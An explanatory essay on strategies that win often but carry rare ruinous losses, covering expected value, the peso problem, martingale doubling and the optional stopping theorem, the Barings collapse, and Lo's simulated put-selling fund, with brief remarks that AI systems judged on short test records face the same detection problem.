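# High win-rate strategies with hidden ruin risk, and why short track records miss it

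## Win rate, average result and ruin

A hidden-tail strategy is a way of betting, investing or acting that brings frequent small gains and, rarely, a loss big enough to cancel them many times over. Examples are doubling the stake after each lost bet and selling insurance against stock-market crashes. Until the large loss arrives, the results look like those of a skilled trader, and someone who sees only the results may be unable to tell the difference. Gamblers have known about the problem for centuries, and financial economists have studied it closely. It also arises with AI systems, which developers train by trial and error and then judge on a limited number of test runs.

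The win rate is the share of trials (bets, months, test runs) that end in a gain, regardless of the size of the gains and losses. The expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by probability, including those that have not yet occurred. A tail loss is a rare loss that is very large compared with the usual gains. Ruin is a loss after which the account, fund or agent cannot continue. Whether a loss means ruin depends on who takes it, since losing 150 wipes out an account of 100 but takes only 1.5% of an account of 10,000. A track record is the series of results so far, and a clean record is one with no tail loss. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a learned policy is one produced by training.

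### A bet that wins 99% of the time

Take a bet that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 with probability 0.01. Its win rate is 99%. Its expected value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51,

so someone who plays it 100 times should expect to end up 51 behind.

Most short records of this bet do not show that. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no loss in n trials is 0.99^n, which is 0.605 for 50 trials and 0.366 for 100. The probability of at least one loss first exceeds one half at the 69th trial. A player who stops after 50 trials will more likely than not have won every one, for a profit of 50.

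The average result of a short record is no better a guide than its win rate. Over 50 trials, the average is +1 with no losses, −2.02 with one, and lower still with two or more, so no record of that length can average close to the true −0.51. Over 100 trials, exactly one loss gives an average of exactly −0.51. This has probability 0.370, about the same as the probability of no losses.

In *Fooled by Randomness*, the former options trader Nassim Taleb used a more extreme game. According to Aure's Notes, a book-summary site, the player has a 999 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000. The average result is a loss of about $9 a round, but more than a third of players would get through 1,000 rounds without losing.

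The same book has a trader who says that a market will very probably rise over the coming month, yet holds positions that make money if it falls. Taleb (2012), in *Why We Don’t Know What We Talk About*, explains that the trader is being consistent because a fall, though less likely, would be much larger. If S is today's price and S′ the price next month, the probability that S′ exceeds S can be well above one half while the expected value of S′ is below S. Taleb also blames the banking collapse of 2008 on confusing the two, arguing that banks took "being profitable most of the time" for their mission and so built up positions that lost money on average. The lecture includes no bank's figures to support this claim, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

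### The price of a high win rate

Suppose a bet gains g with probability 1 − e and loses L with probability e. Its expected value is (1 − e)g − eL. The bet is fair, meaning that neither side has an edge, when this equals zero, and solving for the loss gives

L = g(1 − e)/e.

Anyone who can find a partner for fair bets can therefore pick a win rate at will and pay for it in the size of the rare loss. With a gain of 1 per win, the terms are these:

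| Win rate | Loss that makes the bet fair | Chance of 50 wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | practically zero |
| 90% | 9 | 0.005 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.605 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.951 |

None of these rows involves any forecasting ability. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss also gets frequent small wins in exchange for a rare large loss, through a string of even bets. The 1 / −150 bet is worse than fair because its loss is 51 larger than the 99 in the table. That loss happens one time in a hundred, so the bet loses an average of 0.51 per trial.

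The same formula gives the break-even win rate, which is L/(L + g) for a gain of g and a loss of L. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 150, this is 150/151, or 99.34%, so even a 99% win rate is too low. At 99.5%, the same bet would earn an average of about 0.245 a trial. Fifty trials are too few to tell these two win rates apart, because the chance of seeing no losses is 0.605 at 99% and 0.778 at 99.5%.

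### Three strategies with the same clean record

Fifty gains of 1 in a row could come from the losing bet above, from a strategy that makes money on average but can end in ruin, or from real skill. Here is one invented example of each, all with a 99% win rate and a gain of 1 per win.

| Strategy | Loss, 1 time in 100 | Expected value per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Negative expected value | 150 | −0.51 |
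| Positive expected value, ruin possible | 50, the whole account | +0.49 |
| Real skill | 1 | +0.98 |

All three have a 0.605 probability of producing a clean record of 50 trials. The chance of a loss is the same in each, so any run of wins is equally likely under all three and can't be used to tell them apart. A clean record gives some evidence about how often losses occur, which statisticians can express as a confidence bound, but none about how large they are.

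The middle row needs the most care because the strategy is neither a swindle nor a sign of talent. An account owner who withdraws each gain collects 99 on average before losing the 50, which is a decent business for somebody with many such accounts and other money to live on. Each account still has a 39.5% chance of taking the loss within its first 50 trials, before the gains have covered it.

If the owner instead leaves the gains in, the account grows by 2% with each win and drops to zero at the first loss. After 500 trials, the expected value of the account is about 131 times the starting sum, but the probability that any money is left is 0.66%. The average comes entirely from the few accounts that survive, each up almost 20,000-fold, and an owner with one account will almost certainly not have one of them. Expected value is a sound guide for someone who can repeat a bet many times, which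 an owner who has lost everything cannot do.

Strategies like the middle one exist in real markets because people will pay more than the expected cost of a disaster to avoid the risk, as householders do when they buy fire insurance. Whoever takes on the risk is paid fairly for it, but that payment is easy to mistake for a return on skill. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) point out in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that a fund manager with no skill can sell insurance against extreme events and, in a short sample, report steady gains from the premiums alone. A manager shows skill only if the strategy earns more than the going rate for the risks it takes, including those that have not yet caused losses.

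The economist James Hamilton similarly wrote on the blog Econbrowser that some strategies with a likely modest gain and an unlikely huge loss may well beat the market on average if an investor could stick with them forever. But the extra return, he wrote, comes with much higher risk. He advised against investing in a fund if all one knows is that it has earned exceptional returns every year for a decade.

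### Options, strike prices and premiums

Much of the evidence on hidden tail losses comes from trading in options, which are contracts that work much like insurance policies. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance, called the strike price. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at the strike price. The buyer pays the seller a premium for the contract. The seller keeps the premium whatever happens and must pay up if the buyer uses the right.

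Hamilton's post gives an example from when the S&P 500 index of American shares stood near 1250. An investor could pay a premium of about $750 for a put with a strike price of 1150. The put would pay $100 for every point the index was below 1150 on a set date the following March. It was out of the money, meaning that it would pay only if the index ended well below its current level. If the index finished at 1150 or higher, the seller would keep the $750 and owe nothing. At 1100, the seller would owe $5,000, for a net loss of $4,250 after the premium. At 1000, a fall of 20%, the net loss would be $14,250, nineteen times the premium.

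*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) gives the buyer's result from a put as max(0, K − S) − P(1 + r), where K is the strike price, S is the market price when the option falls due, P is the premium and r is the interest rate the buyer could have earned on the premium until then. The seller's result is the negative of this, so the gain can never exceed the premium plus interest, while the loss grows as the price falls. The win-rate formula can be applied by assuming that the index ends either at 1000 or somewhere above 1150. The seller then either loses $14,250 or gains $750, and needs a 95% win rate to break even, ignoring interest.

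### The peso problem

Option premiums are one example of a price that reflects the risk of an event that may never appear in the data. Economists call the resulting difficulty the peso problem, after the Mexican currency. By the mid-1970s Mexico had held the peso at a fixed rate to the US dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid noticeably more interest than American ones. An investor could change dollars into pesos, collect the higher interest and change back at the same rate. Judged by the record, the trade had no risk. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. Economists usually credit the phrase to Milton Friedman, though its origin is uncertain. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credits Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing how such an event affects statistical tests,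 based on peso futures prices before the devaluation.

The long quiet period may have been ordinary, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose peso deposits paid 2 percentage points a year more than dollar deposits, and a devaluation would cost the depositor 44% after counting that extra interest. The extra interest would offset the expected loss if the chance of devaluation were 2/(2 + 44), or about 4.3% a year. At that rate, the probability of twenty years without a devaluation is 0.41.

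Obstfeld defines a peso problem as a situation in which market forecasts reflect the possibility of major events that are relatively rare in the researcher's data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) says that when prices reflect extreme possibilities, financial markets can look flawed even though they are not.

Obstfeld works through the mechanism in a small model of an exchange rate. In each period, the money supply has a probability π of jumping permanently, which would sharply weaken the home currency. Traders know this, so in periods without a jump they expect, on average, a slightly weaker currency than they get, and in the period of the jump they expect a much stronger one. The two errors cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities, 1 − π and π, so the forecasts are unbiased. But if an economist's data stop before the jump, they contain only the small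 errors, which tend to be in the same direction, and the market's forecasts will look biased in standard tests.

In the model, sensible traders can appear to be wrong about a currency's direction. Each quiet period leads them to take the threat slightly less seriously, so the currency tends to rise while they still expect it to fall. Obstfeld found this pattern in monthly dollar exchange rates against four currencies from 1975 to 1985, although only the estimate for the yen was more than two standard errors from zero. He describes the peso problem as "essentially one of small-sample inference". A reliable inference requires many similar episodes, including some in which the feared event happened, so more months from the same calm period would not be enough.

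The traders' small errors are profits for an investor on the other side. The carry trade, a common currency strategy, earns these profits by borrowing in currencies with low interest rates and lending in currencies with high ones. Its average returns have been high, and Burnside and colleagues tested whether a disaster missing from the data could explain them. They compared the ordinary trade with a version that also buys options to cap its losses. After adjusting for risk, they found that the protected version's average profit was not statistically different from zero. They concluded that the ordinary trade's profits were compensation for the risk of an event that had not occurred in their sample.

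Burnside and colleagues estimate that the loss on the trade in that event would be surprisingly moderate, but would come when investors value each dollar very highly. They concede that their method can always find some pair of numbers, a loss and a value of money in the bad state, that fits the observed profits. They respond with a separate calculation from the stock market, which gave the same value of money in the bad state. That makes their account more believable, but it is still an inference about something absent from the data. If it is right, the carry trade belongs in the middle row of the table above, as a risk that pays.

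Goetzmann and colleagues suspect that peso problems are everywhere in fund management, because investors reward managers whose returns are high relative to their volatility, and selling insurance against rare events produces such returns. They warn that when a manager is free to sell such insurance, even years of results may be a "small sample".

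## Recognising a doubling system

Gamblers call the doubling system the martingale. The gambler doubles the stake after each loss and returns to the starting stake after a win. On even-money bets, such as red at roulette, this produces a long series of small gains. A cycle is a run of bets that ends when the gambler either wins or runs out of money.

### The arithmetic of a cycle

Suppose a gambler has 1,023 units and starts with a stake of 1. The cycle can last at most ten bets.

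| Bet | Stake | Lost so far | Cycle result if this bet wins | Cycle result if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 | −7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 | −15 |
| 10 | 512 | 511 | +1 | −1,023 |

After k losses the gambler is down 2^k − 1 and stakes 2^k, so a win at any point leaves a gain of exactly 1. A gambler with capital of 2^n − 1 can afford n bets, and loses everything only if all n lose. If each bet loses with probability q, independently of the others, that happens with probability q^n. The expected result of a cycle is therefore

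(1 − q^n) × 1 − q^n × (2^n − 1) = 1 − (2q)^n.

In a fair game, the probability q of losing each bet is one half, and the expected result is zero however large the capital. If the capital covers n = 10 bets in a row, the gambler wins 1,023 cycles in 1,024 on average, or 99.90%. A gambler who sets the winnings aside and starts each cycle with 1,023 units has a probability of about 0.91 of winning 100 cycles in a row, for a profit of 100 units, or nearly 10% of the capital.

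A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red loses with probability 19/37. A cycle still wins 99.87% of the time, and 100 cycles all win with probability 0.88. But (2q)^10 is now 1.306, so the average result is about −0.31 units per cycle. The casino keeps an average of 1/37 of every unit staked, and the average cycle stakes 11.3 units. All ten bets contribute about equally to that total, because each stake is twice the last and the gambler is about half as likely to reach it.

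More capital makes the track record look better but lowers the average result. A roulette player with 1,048,575 units can afford twenty bets and will lose everything in fewer than two cycles per million, but the average result falls to −0.70 units per cycle.

### Why a win that must come eventually does not help

The optional stopping theorem counters the usual defence of doubling, which is that nobody loses forever. The theorem is about martingale processes, which are sequences whose expected next value equals their present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A martingale process is different from the betting system of the same name.

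Write X₀ for the starting wealth, Xₙ for the wealth after n bets and T for the bet at which the gambler stops. The decision to stop may depend on anything that has happened so far but not on future results. LaLonde (2013), in *The Martingale Stopping Theorem*, proves that the expected value of X_T equals that of X₀ if any one of these conditions holds:

- T never exceeds some fixed number of bets N.
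- Wealth always stays within fixed limits, and play ends with probability 1.
- The expected number of bets is finite, and there is a fixed limit on how much one bet can change the gambler's wealth.

The first case has a short proof. Suppose that after stopping, the gambler stakes zero on each remaining bet up to the Nth. Each of the N bets then has an expected change of zero, because the gambler chooses the stake before seeing the result. Expected wealth after N bets therefore equals starting wealth. The gambler has certainly stopped by then, so wealth after N bets is X_T. The doubler with 1,023 units always stops within 10 bets, so the proof applies with N = 10.

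A doubler with unlimited money and time meets none of the three conditions. A losing run can have any length, so no fixed N limits it, and the debt before the win can exceed any limit. The third condition comes closest to holding, since a fair coin needs only 2 flips on average to produce the first win, but it fails because the stakes have no upper limit.

A gambler who can keep doubling without limit has a positive expected result. McDonald (2006), in *Notes on Doubling Strategies*, adds up the chances of winning 1 at the first flip, the second and so on, and gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the gambler is limited to N flips, the possibility of losing them all lowers the expected result by (2^N − 1)/2^N. That amount approaches 1 as N grows, even though the probability of losing every flip approaches zero. With infinitely many flips there is no final losing bet, so no loss cancels the gain.

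The theorem can still fail with a fixed stake if play can go on indefinitely. Erdil's *Optional stopping* gives the example of a player with unlimited money who bets $1 on each flip until reaching a chosen profit. The player reaches it with probability 1, but the expected number of flips is infinite, and the third condition requires it to be finite. Both this player and the one who doubles must be able to survive any finite loss, which no bank, fund or person can do.

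The theorem also gives the probability that a gambler with limited money reaches a target. Suppose the gambler starts with s units in a fair game and plays until the money is either gone or has grown to M. If P is the probability of reaching M, expected final wealth is P × M. This must equal s, so P = s/M. Polyanskiy derives this gambler's ruin formula in *Martingales II* for bets of one unit, but the argument works for any pattern of stakes that keeps wealth between 0 and M and eventually ends play.

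A gambler with 1,023 units therefore has a 1,023/1,024 chance of reaching 1,024, whether by doubling or by betting one unit at a time. Doubling finishes in about 2 bets on average, compared with 1,023 for unit stakes. The chance of turning 1,023 into 2,046 is one half, and no staking plan can raise it. The chance falls towards zero as the target rises.

### When bold betting is the best choice

Mathematicians have good reason not to dismiss all doubling as foolish. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who must reach a fixed sum in a game with unfavourable odds, and found that the best plan is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

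Suppose a gambler has 8 units, needs 16 and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.45. Staking all 8 at once succeeds 45% of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds only about 17% of the time, because the gambler then stakes far more in total at unfavourable odds.

LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies* proves that no strategy has a better chance of success than bold play. Let F(x) be the probability that bold play succeeds from a fortune of x, let p be the chance of winning a bet and let q = 1 − p. If the gambler stakes some other amount y and then returns to bold play, the chance of success is pF(x + y) + qF(x − y). The proof shows that this never exceeds F(x), first for fortunes that are binary fractions of the target (halves, quarters, eighths) and then, by continuity, for all others. Because a single departure from bold play never helps, a series of them can't either. Infinitely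 many other strategies do as well as bold play.

With 1,023 units and a target of 1,024, bold play means staking 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, which is the doubling system. On the roulette wheel above, it succeeds 99.87% of the time. Unit bets succeed 94.7% of the time, according to a formula in *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025). So the objection is right for someone who has 1,023 units, needs 1,024 by tomorrow and will then stop.

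It doesn't justify running one cycle after another. A roulette player who wants to double 1,023 units has a 48.6% chance with a single bet on red. The chance of doing it by winning 1,023 doubling cycles in a row, with the winnings set aside, is 27%.

When the odds favour the bettor, the advice reverses and smaller stakes are safer. In Whelan's example, a player with 100 units wins 50.5% of even-money bets. Staking one unit at a time gives the player an 86.5% chance of never going broke, however high the target, and larger stakes lower that chance. A trader with a real advantage therefore has good reason to keep positions small, so doubling after losses is some evidence against any claim to have one.

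### Averaging down at Barings

In markets, traders usually double by averaging down, which means buying more of something as its price falls. Suppose a trader buys 1 share at 100, 2 at 90, 4 at 80 and 8 at 70. The 15 shares cost 1,160, or about 77.33 each, so a rise from 70 to 78 puts the whole position in profit. If the price drops to 60 instead, the loss grows from 110 to 260.

The best-known case is Nick Leeson, whose trading destroyed the British merchant bank Barings in February 1995. Leeson had run the bank's futures office in Singapore since July 1992. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and exchanges require traders to post cash, called margin, against possible losses. Leeson's authorised job was to exploit small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges in futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. Such trades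 carry little risk because each purchase has a matching sale. Leeson instead bet on the direction of the market and booked the trades in a concealed error account, number 88888.

Brown and Steenbeek (2001) argue in *Doubling* that Leeson followed a doubling strategy. In a memoir they quote, Leeson recalls being "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off" in the spring of 1993. By July a £6 million loss had become a profit. He always recovered his losses until that October, after which they built up.

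On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and Japanese shares fell sharply over the following week. The case study *Not Just One Man* reports that Leeson's account 88888 held 27,158 Nikkei contracts on 27 January and 60,846 on 22 February, all bets on a rise. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he briefly won back all the year's losses early in February, but then the markets turned again. The final loss, including the cost of closing the positions, was £927 million, against Barings' capital of about £350 million.

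Brown and Steenbeek tested the doubling claim in two ways. First, they compared Leeson's net position with the running profit or loss on each day from late January to late February 1995. The position grew as the losses grew, a relationship significant at the 1% level, and Leeson sold only modest amounts, when he was ahead. This is direct evidence that he added to a losing bet, but it covers only a month, and two quantities that both trend for a month tend to correlate even without a causal link.

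The second test used total trading in Nikkei futures in Singapore, assuming Leeson's trades were large enough to affect it. Leeson was betting on rising shares and falling Japanese government bonds, so Brown and Steenbeek compared each day's Nikkei return minus the bond return with the next day's trading volume. Between November 1994 and the collapse, each additional percentage point of loss was followed by about 4,400 more contracts, compared with a base of about 25,800. Gains had no significant effect in that period, and neither gains nor losses had one from July to October 1994.

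The volume results are less clear-cut than that contrast implies. A weaker form of the pattern continued after Leeson left, which Brown and Steenbeek attribute to his positions being unwound. They found no sign of doubling in bond futures, where he also had a large losing position. He had sold Nikkei options too, so doubling doesn't account for the whole loss. The evidence is good that Leeson raised his bets as losses mounted in the final weeks, and the memoir suggests that the habit began earlier, but this doesn't establish a strict rule of doubling from 1992 onwards.

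Barings' managers, meanwhile, saw a steadily profitable trader. *Not Just One Man* sets the profits reported to them beside the actual results established by the official inquiry:

| Period | Reported profit (£ million) | Actual result (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 |
| January–February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 |

Leeson produced these reported profits by fraud, altering the prices on trades between accounts so that gains went to the official accounts and losses to 88888. A trader who doubles after losses can also have a clean record without fraud, if he has been lucky so far. In either case, the size of the positions is better evidence of doubling than the profits are. Brown and Steenbeek cite the Singapore government's inquiry, which found that stopping Leeson at the end of January would have limited the loss to about a quarter of the final figure. Barings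 could probably have survived a loss of that size.

### Signs in a trading record

*Double or Nothing*, a draft paper by Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004), simulated a trader using a doubling system on a stock-market index, with 24 trading steps a year. The trader avoided failure, defined as a loss of more than twice the initial position, in 99.61% of years. In the years without a failure, the trader's Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) was 1.96, compared with 0.71 for the index in the same conditions. With the failures included, the trader's ratio was only 0.05. If years are independent, about 96% of ten-year records would contain no failure.

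An examiner who can see the individual bets needs only a few losing runs to spot a doubling system, without waiting for the one that ends in ruin. In a fair game, a record of 100 cycles without ruin contains roughly 100 losing bets, and the stake doubles after each one. The same check works on an AI agent that sets its own stakes.

The pattern is harder to recognise in real trades. The draft looked for it in daily records from 40 Australian share funds between 1995 and 2002. For each fund, it estimated how purchases of a stock depended on the position's current value, its cost and its previous high point. A doubler buys more as a position falls further below its high point, and sells the gains once it rises above that point. Six of the 40 funds fitted this description. All six paid their managers an annual performance bonus, and none had managers who owned a significant stake. The pattern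 appeared in individual stocks but not in the funds' total shareholdings, which limits the damage from any one losing position. The draft presents its findings as suggestive.

Buying after a fall can be sensible. Some funds keep each stock at a fixed share of the portfolio and must buy when its price drops, though the draft found this explained little of the trading it observed. Other investors buy because they think the stock has become cheap. A manager may also raise leverage after poor results to lift the year's Sharpe ratio, which is a different problem from doubling. Checking whether the trader's own purchase price affects the size of the next trade can help identify a doubler. An investor who thinks a share is cheap at 70 should want the same holding whether the first purchase was at 100 or at 75, but a doubler will want more in the first case because the loss to recover is larger.

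A trader who hides positions may still need cash to support them. Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled*, reports that Barings advanced £742 million to fund Leeson's trading, more than twice its capital. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that managers never asked why they were apparently lending clients over £300 million against collateral of about £31 million (Hansard, 1995). If a supposedly low-risk business reports steady profits but needs more and more cash, its positions should be examined.

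The other sign is a series of drawdowns (falls from the highest point so far) that always recover. In the fair game above, about half of all clean 100-cycle records include a run of at least seven losses, which takes the gambler down by at least 127 units, an eighth of the capital. The next win recovers everything, whereas a gambler with constant stakes would need seven wins to make up for seven losses. In a doubler's record, the largest single gain comes at the end of the deepest drawdown, because the stake is largest then. Monthly figures can hide these drawdowns if the fall and recovery happen within the same month. A list of closed trades can hide them altogether, since a trader who averages down and sells only after a recovery will have no losses to list.

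## Recognising a strategy that sells protection against rare losses

Someone who sells insurance can suffer a large loss on a single contract, whereas a doubling system needs a run of losing bets. In financial markets, the usual contract is an out-of-the-money put on a share index. Traders call a sold put a short-volatility position because it gains in calm markets and loses in violent ones.

### One trade, step by step

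In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, the economist Andrew Lo (2001) invented a fund that only sells put options on the S&P 500, gave it $10 million and listed its trades for 1992. In the first trade, on 20 December 1991, the index stands at 387.04 and the fund sells 2,300 puts that expire in March, with a strike price of 360, 7% below the index. Each put covers 100 times the index and sells for $4.625 per unit of the index, so the fund collects 2,300 × 100 × $4.625 = $1,063,750, or 10.6% of its capital.

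The fund owes nothing if the index ends at 360 or higher, and $230,000 for each point below that. The premium covers the first 4.625 points, so the fund loses money only if the index falls by more than 8.2%.

| Fall in the index by March | Owed to the buyers | Gain or loss after premium | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +$1.06 million | +11% |
| 10% | $2.68 million | −$1.62 million | −16% |
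| 15% | $7.13 million | −$6.07 million | −61% |
| 20% | $11.58 million | −$10.52 million | −105% |
| 21.7% | $13.10 million | −$12.03 million | −120% |

The last row repeats the market's fall in October 1987, the worst month in the data that Santa-Clara and Saretto (2004) examined in *Option Strategies*. Any fall of more than 19.4% by March wipes out the fund and leaves it in debt.

The danger comes from the number of puts. Lo's fund sells eight times as many as a seller with $10 million could cover if the index went to zero. A seller who stayed within that limit of 281 puts would earn a premium of only 1.3% of capital and would lose 14.7% in a repeat of October 1987.

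### Margin calls

The exchange demands margin at the start and recalculates the amount every day, so it doesn't have to wait until March to find out whether a seller can pay. In Lo's version, you calculate the margin on each put by taking 15% of the index, subtracting the gap between the index and the strike price, subtracting the put's price, and multiplying the result by 100. For the first trade this comes to $6.07 million, which is exactly what the fund would lose if the index fell by 15%. Lo assumes a further reserve of 66% of the margin, so $10 million of capital supports about $6 million of margin.

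When the index falls, the gap to the strike price narrows and the required margin rises, even if the puts are still out of the money. This happened to Lo's fund in the autumn of 1992. On 18 September, with the index at 422.92, it sold 2,370 puts with a strike price of 400. By 16 October the index had fallen 2.6% to 411.73. The margin had risen from $8.33 million to $10.20 million, but the fund's capital could support only $8.06 million. The fund had to buy back 497 puts at 7, for a total of $347,900, after selling them at 5.375. Those puts expired worthless in December, so keeping them until then would have cost the fund nothing.

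In a crash, a margin call can ruin a seller who would have survived by holding the position to expiry. Suppose the index drops 15% within a few weeks of the first trade, and demand for protection pushes the price of the puts to 50. Buying back all 2,300 would cost $11.5 million, more than the fund has. If the index stayed at that level until March, the same puts would cost $7.13 million. The fund would lose 61% of its capital but survive, if its broker let it wait.

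### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo called the fund Capital Decimation Partners. On each monthly expiry date, it sold as many puts as its margin allowed, all about 7% out of the money and with no more than three months to run. Lo applied this rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million grows to | $2.72 billion | $367 million |
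| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund made money every calendar year and gained 33.6% in 1994, when the index lost 1.6%. It used no forecasts, and Lo thinks few investors would pay hedge-fund fees for it if they knew its trading rule.

The simulation slightly overstates the fund's returns. A reader of Econbrowser checked the 1992 trades and noticed that Lo's table shows too much profit on the first 2,300 puts. The entries add up to $1.87 million, although the fund had sold those puts for only $1.06 million. A smaller omission partly offsets this error, leaving a net overstatement of about $755,000. Correcting it would reduce the 1992 return from 46.9% to about 39%, and if the later returns are right, $100 million would have grown to about $2.6 billion.

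The monthly returns contain some warning. In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 31.5% while the index lost 14%. But the fund gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and was soon above its previous peak. An investor could easily have taken this as proof that the fund could survive a crisis. The index's worst monthly loss in those eight years was 8.9%, so the record includes no fall on the scale of October 1987.

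Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, produces the same kind of payoff without holding any options. It uses delta hedging, which means adjusting a holding of shares so that its value moves like an option's. To copy a sold put, the fund buys more shares as the price falls and sells them as it rises. In one week of the example, the share price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund's holding jumps from 5,850 shares to 33,013.

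This resembles averaging down, although the size of the holding depends on the share price and the time left, not on what the fund paid. Checking whether past purchase prices affect the next trade can expose a doubler but would miss this strategy. Lo doubts that an investor who received such position reports for 500 different shares would recognise the risk.

### Are the sellers fairly paid?

Lo accepts that selling such insurance can be a legitimate business. Reinsurers cover catastrophes, but they study the possible losses and hold reserves to match. There is a long-running dispute over whether option sellers also earn more than they should expect to pay out. It concerns the volatility risk premium, which is the amount by which implied volatility exceeds the volatility that follows. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings that would justify an option's price.

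The older evidence strongly favours the sellers. In *Expected Option Returns*, Coval and Shumway (2001) studied straddles. A straddle combines a put and a call with the same strike price, and pays off after a large move in either direction. They balanced the two options to remove exposure to the market's direction, and found that buyers still lost about 3% a week on average. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes cite an earlier estimate that buyers of puts far out of the money lost 95% of their money per month. They caution that option returns are so lopsided that standard measures, including the Sharpe ratio, can mislead.

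A crash missing from the data could explain such figures, as in the peso problem. Santa-Clara and Saretto tested this with S&P 500 options data from 1985 onwards, which include October 1987. They added extra copies of that month and calculated how much a fairly cautious investor would then put into each strategy. Even with three such crashes in about seventeen years, the investor would sell puts. They estimate that a crash of that size would need a 2.5% chance of occurring each month to justify the prices, compared with a historical frequency of about 0.3%. This is good evidence against the simplest peso explanation, but the test doesn't cover the effect of a month worse than October 1987, and there have been three since 1802.

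Santa-Clara and Saretto asked how much of the premium a seller could have collected. The gap between buying and selling prices cut the average return from selling puts 10% out of the money by 6.9 percentage points a month. Margin calls did more damage. The simulated investor met them by selling Treasury bills and then shares, and had to close the option position when those ran out. One of the best strategies sold puts and calls that were both 5% out of the money. The whole portfolio's average return fell from a gain of 2.7% a month to a loss of 1.0%, because the forced closures came when the options were most expensive.

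That result depends on the size of the positions. Santa-Clara and Saretto used the sizes that were best for an investor who faced no margin calls, and smaller positions would have survived more often. An index run by the options exchange Cboe tracks a seller who backs S&P 500 puts with Treasury bills and uses no leverage. According to Cboe's *Generating Income and Managing Risk*, the index returned 9.40% a year from July 1986 to August 2023, against 9.91% for the S&P 500, with about two thirds of the volatility. Its worst fall from a peak was 33%, compared with about 50% for shares. Cboe earns money from options trading, and its charts of the index may include back-tested data, according to a Cboe factsheet. Still, the index survived the crashes of 1987 and 2008.

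More recent research suggests that the extra payment has disappeared. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, measured how much option buyers gained or lost beyond what their exposure to the stock market would explain. The ratio of that figure to its volatility rose from −0.6 before May 2012 to 0.09 afterwards. Most of the change came before the March 2020 crash, so buyers' gains in the crash don't account for it. A June 2026 revision, quoted in Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026), extends the data to 2025 and reaches the same conclusion.

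Dew-Becker and Giglio argue that small investors used to find it easy to buy options but hard to sell them, so dealers had to take the other side and charged for the risk. As selling became easier and hedging cheaper, the overcharge disappeared. To check whether ordinary investors had ever demanded so much for bearing crash risk, the two researchers simulated copies of puts, made by trading the stock market itself, back to 1926. The copies didn't show the heavy losses of real puts, which supports the idea that the old premium came from the options market rather than from a general fear of crashes.

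Cboe, by contrast, reports that implied volatility has exceeded actual volatility by an average of 3.33 percentage points since 2013. The two findings are compatible because Dew-Becker and Giglio also find that sellers still earn a premium, though one no larger than the normal reward for a position that loses money when shares fall. An average gap in volatility also gives little weight to the few turbulent months in which sellers pay out most.

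Traders also disagree about the premium. The volatility fund Capstone says in *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium* that the premium in short-term S&P 500 options has averaged zero since the Covid turmoil, while others quoted in *The options experts who think vol selling is a broken trade* think it comes and goes. Investors have still put more money into selling volatility. Premialab's *The Options Experts who Think Vol Selling is a Broken Trade* estimates that exchange-traded funds that sell volatility have grown from $15 billion to more than $80 billion since early 2022, and that bank programmes may hold another $92 billion.

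*Sizing the Risk* (2025) is more favourable to sellers and reports the best risk-adjusted returns for very short-dated puts far out of the money. Those puts also have the rarest losses, so they are the most likely to look good in a sample with few crashes. Sellers were probably overpaid until about 2012, but simulations that rely on those years are a poor guide to what a seller can expect now.

### Why good pay does not prevent ruin

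Suppose sellers are in fact very well paid. In each quarter there is a 1% chance that the market repeats its fall of October 1987, and otherwise the puts expire worthless. On these terms, the position in Lo's first trade earns an average of

0.99 × $1.06 million − 0.01 × $12.03 million = $0.93 million

a quarter, or 9.3% of the starting capital. A fund that takes out its profits and repeats the trade still has a 27.5% chance of ruin within eight years. Doubling the premium wouldn't save it, because the crash would still cost $10.97 million after the premium.

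The seller of 281 puts has the same expected profit on each one. A crash would cost that seller about eleven quarters' premiums, and the business could continue. An investor can therefore accept that a strategy makes money on average and still reject a fund that runs it with too much leverage.

### The same payoff in other markets

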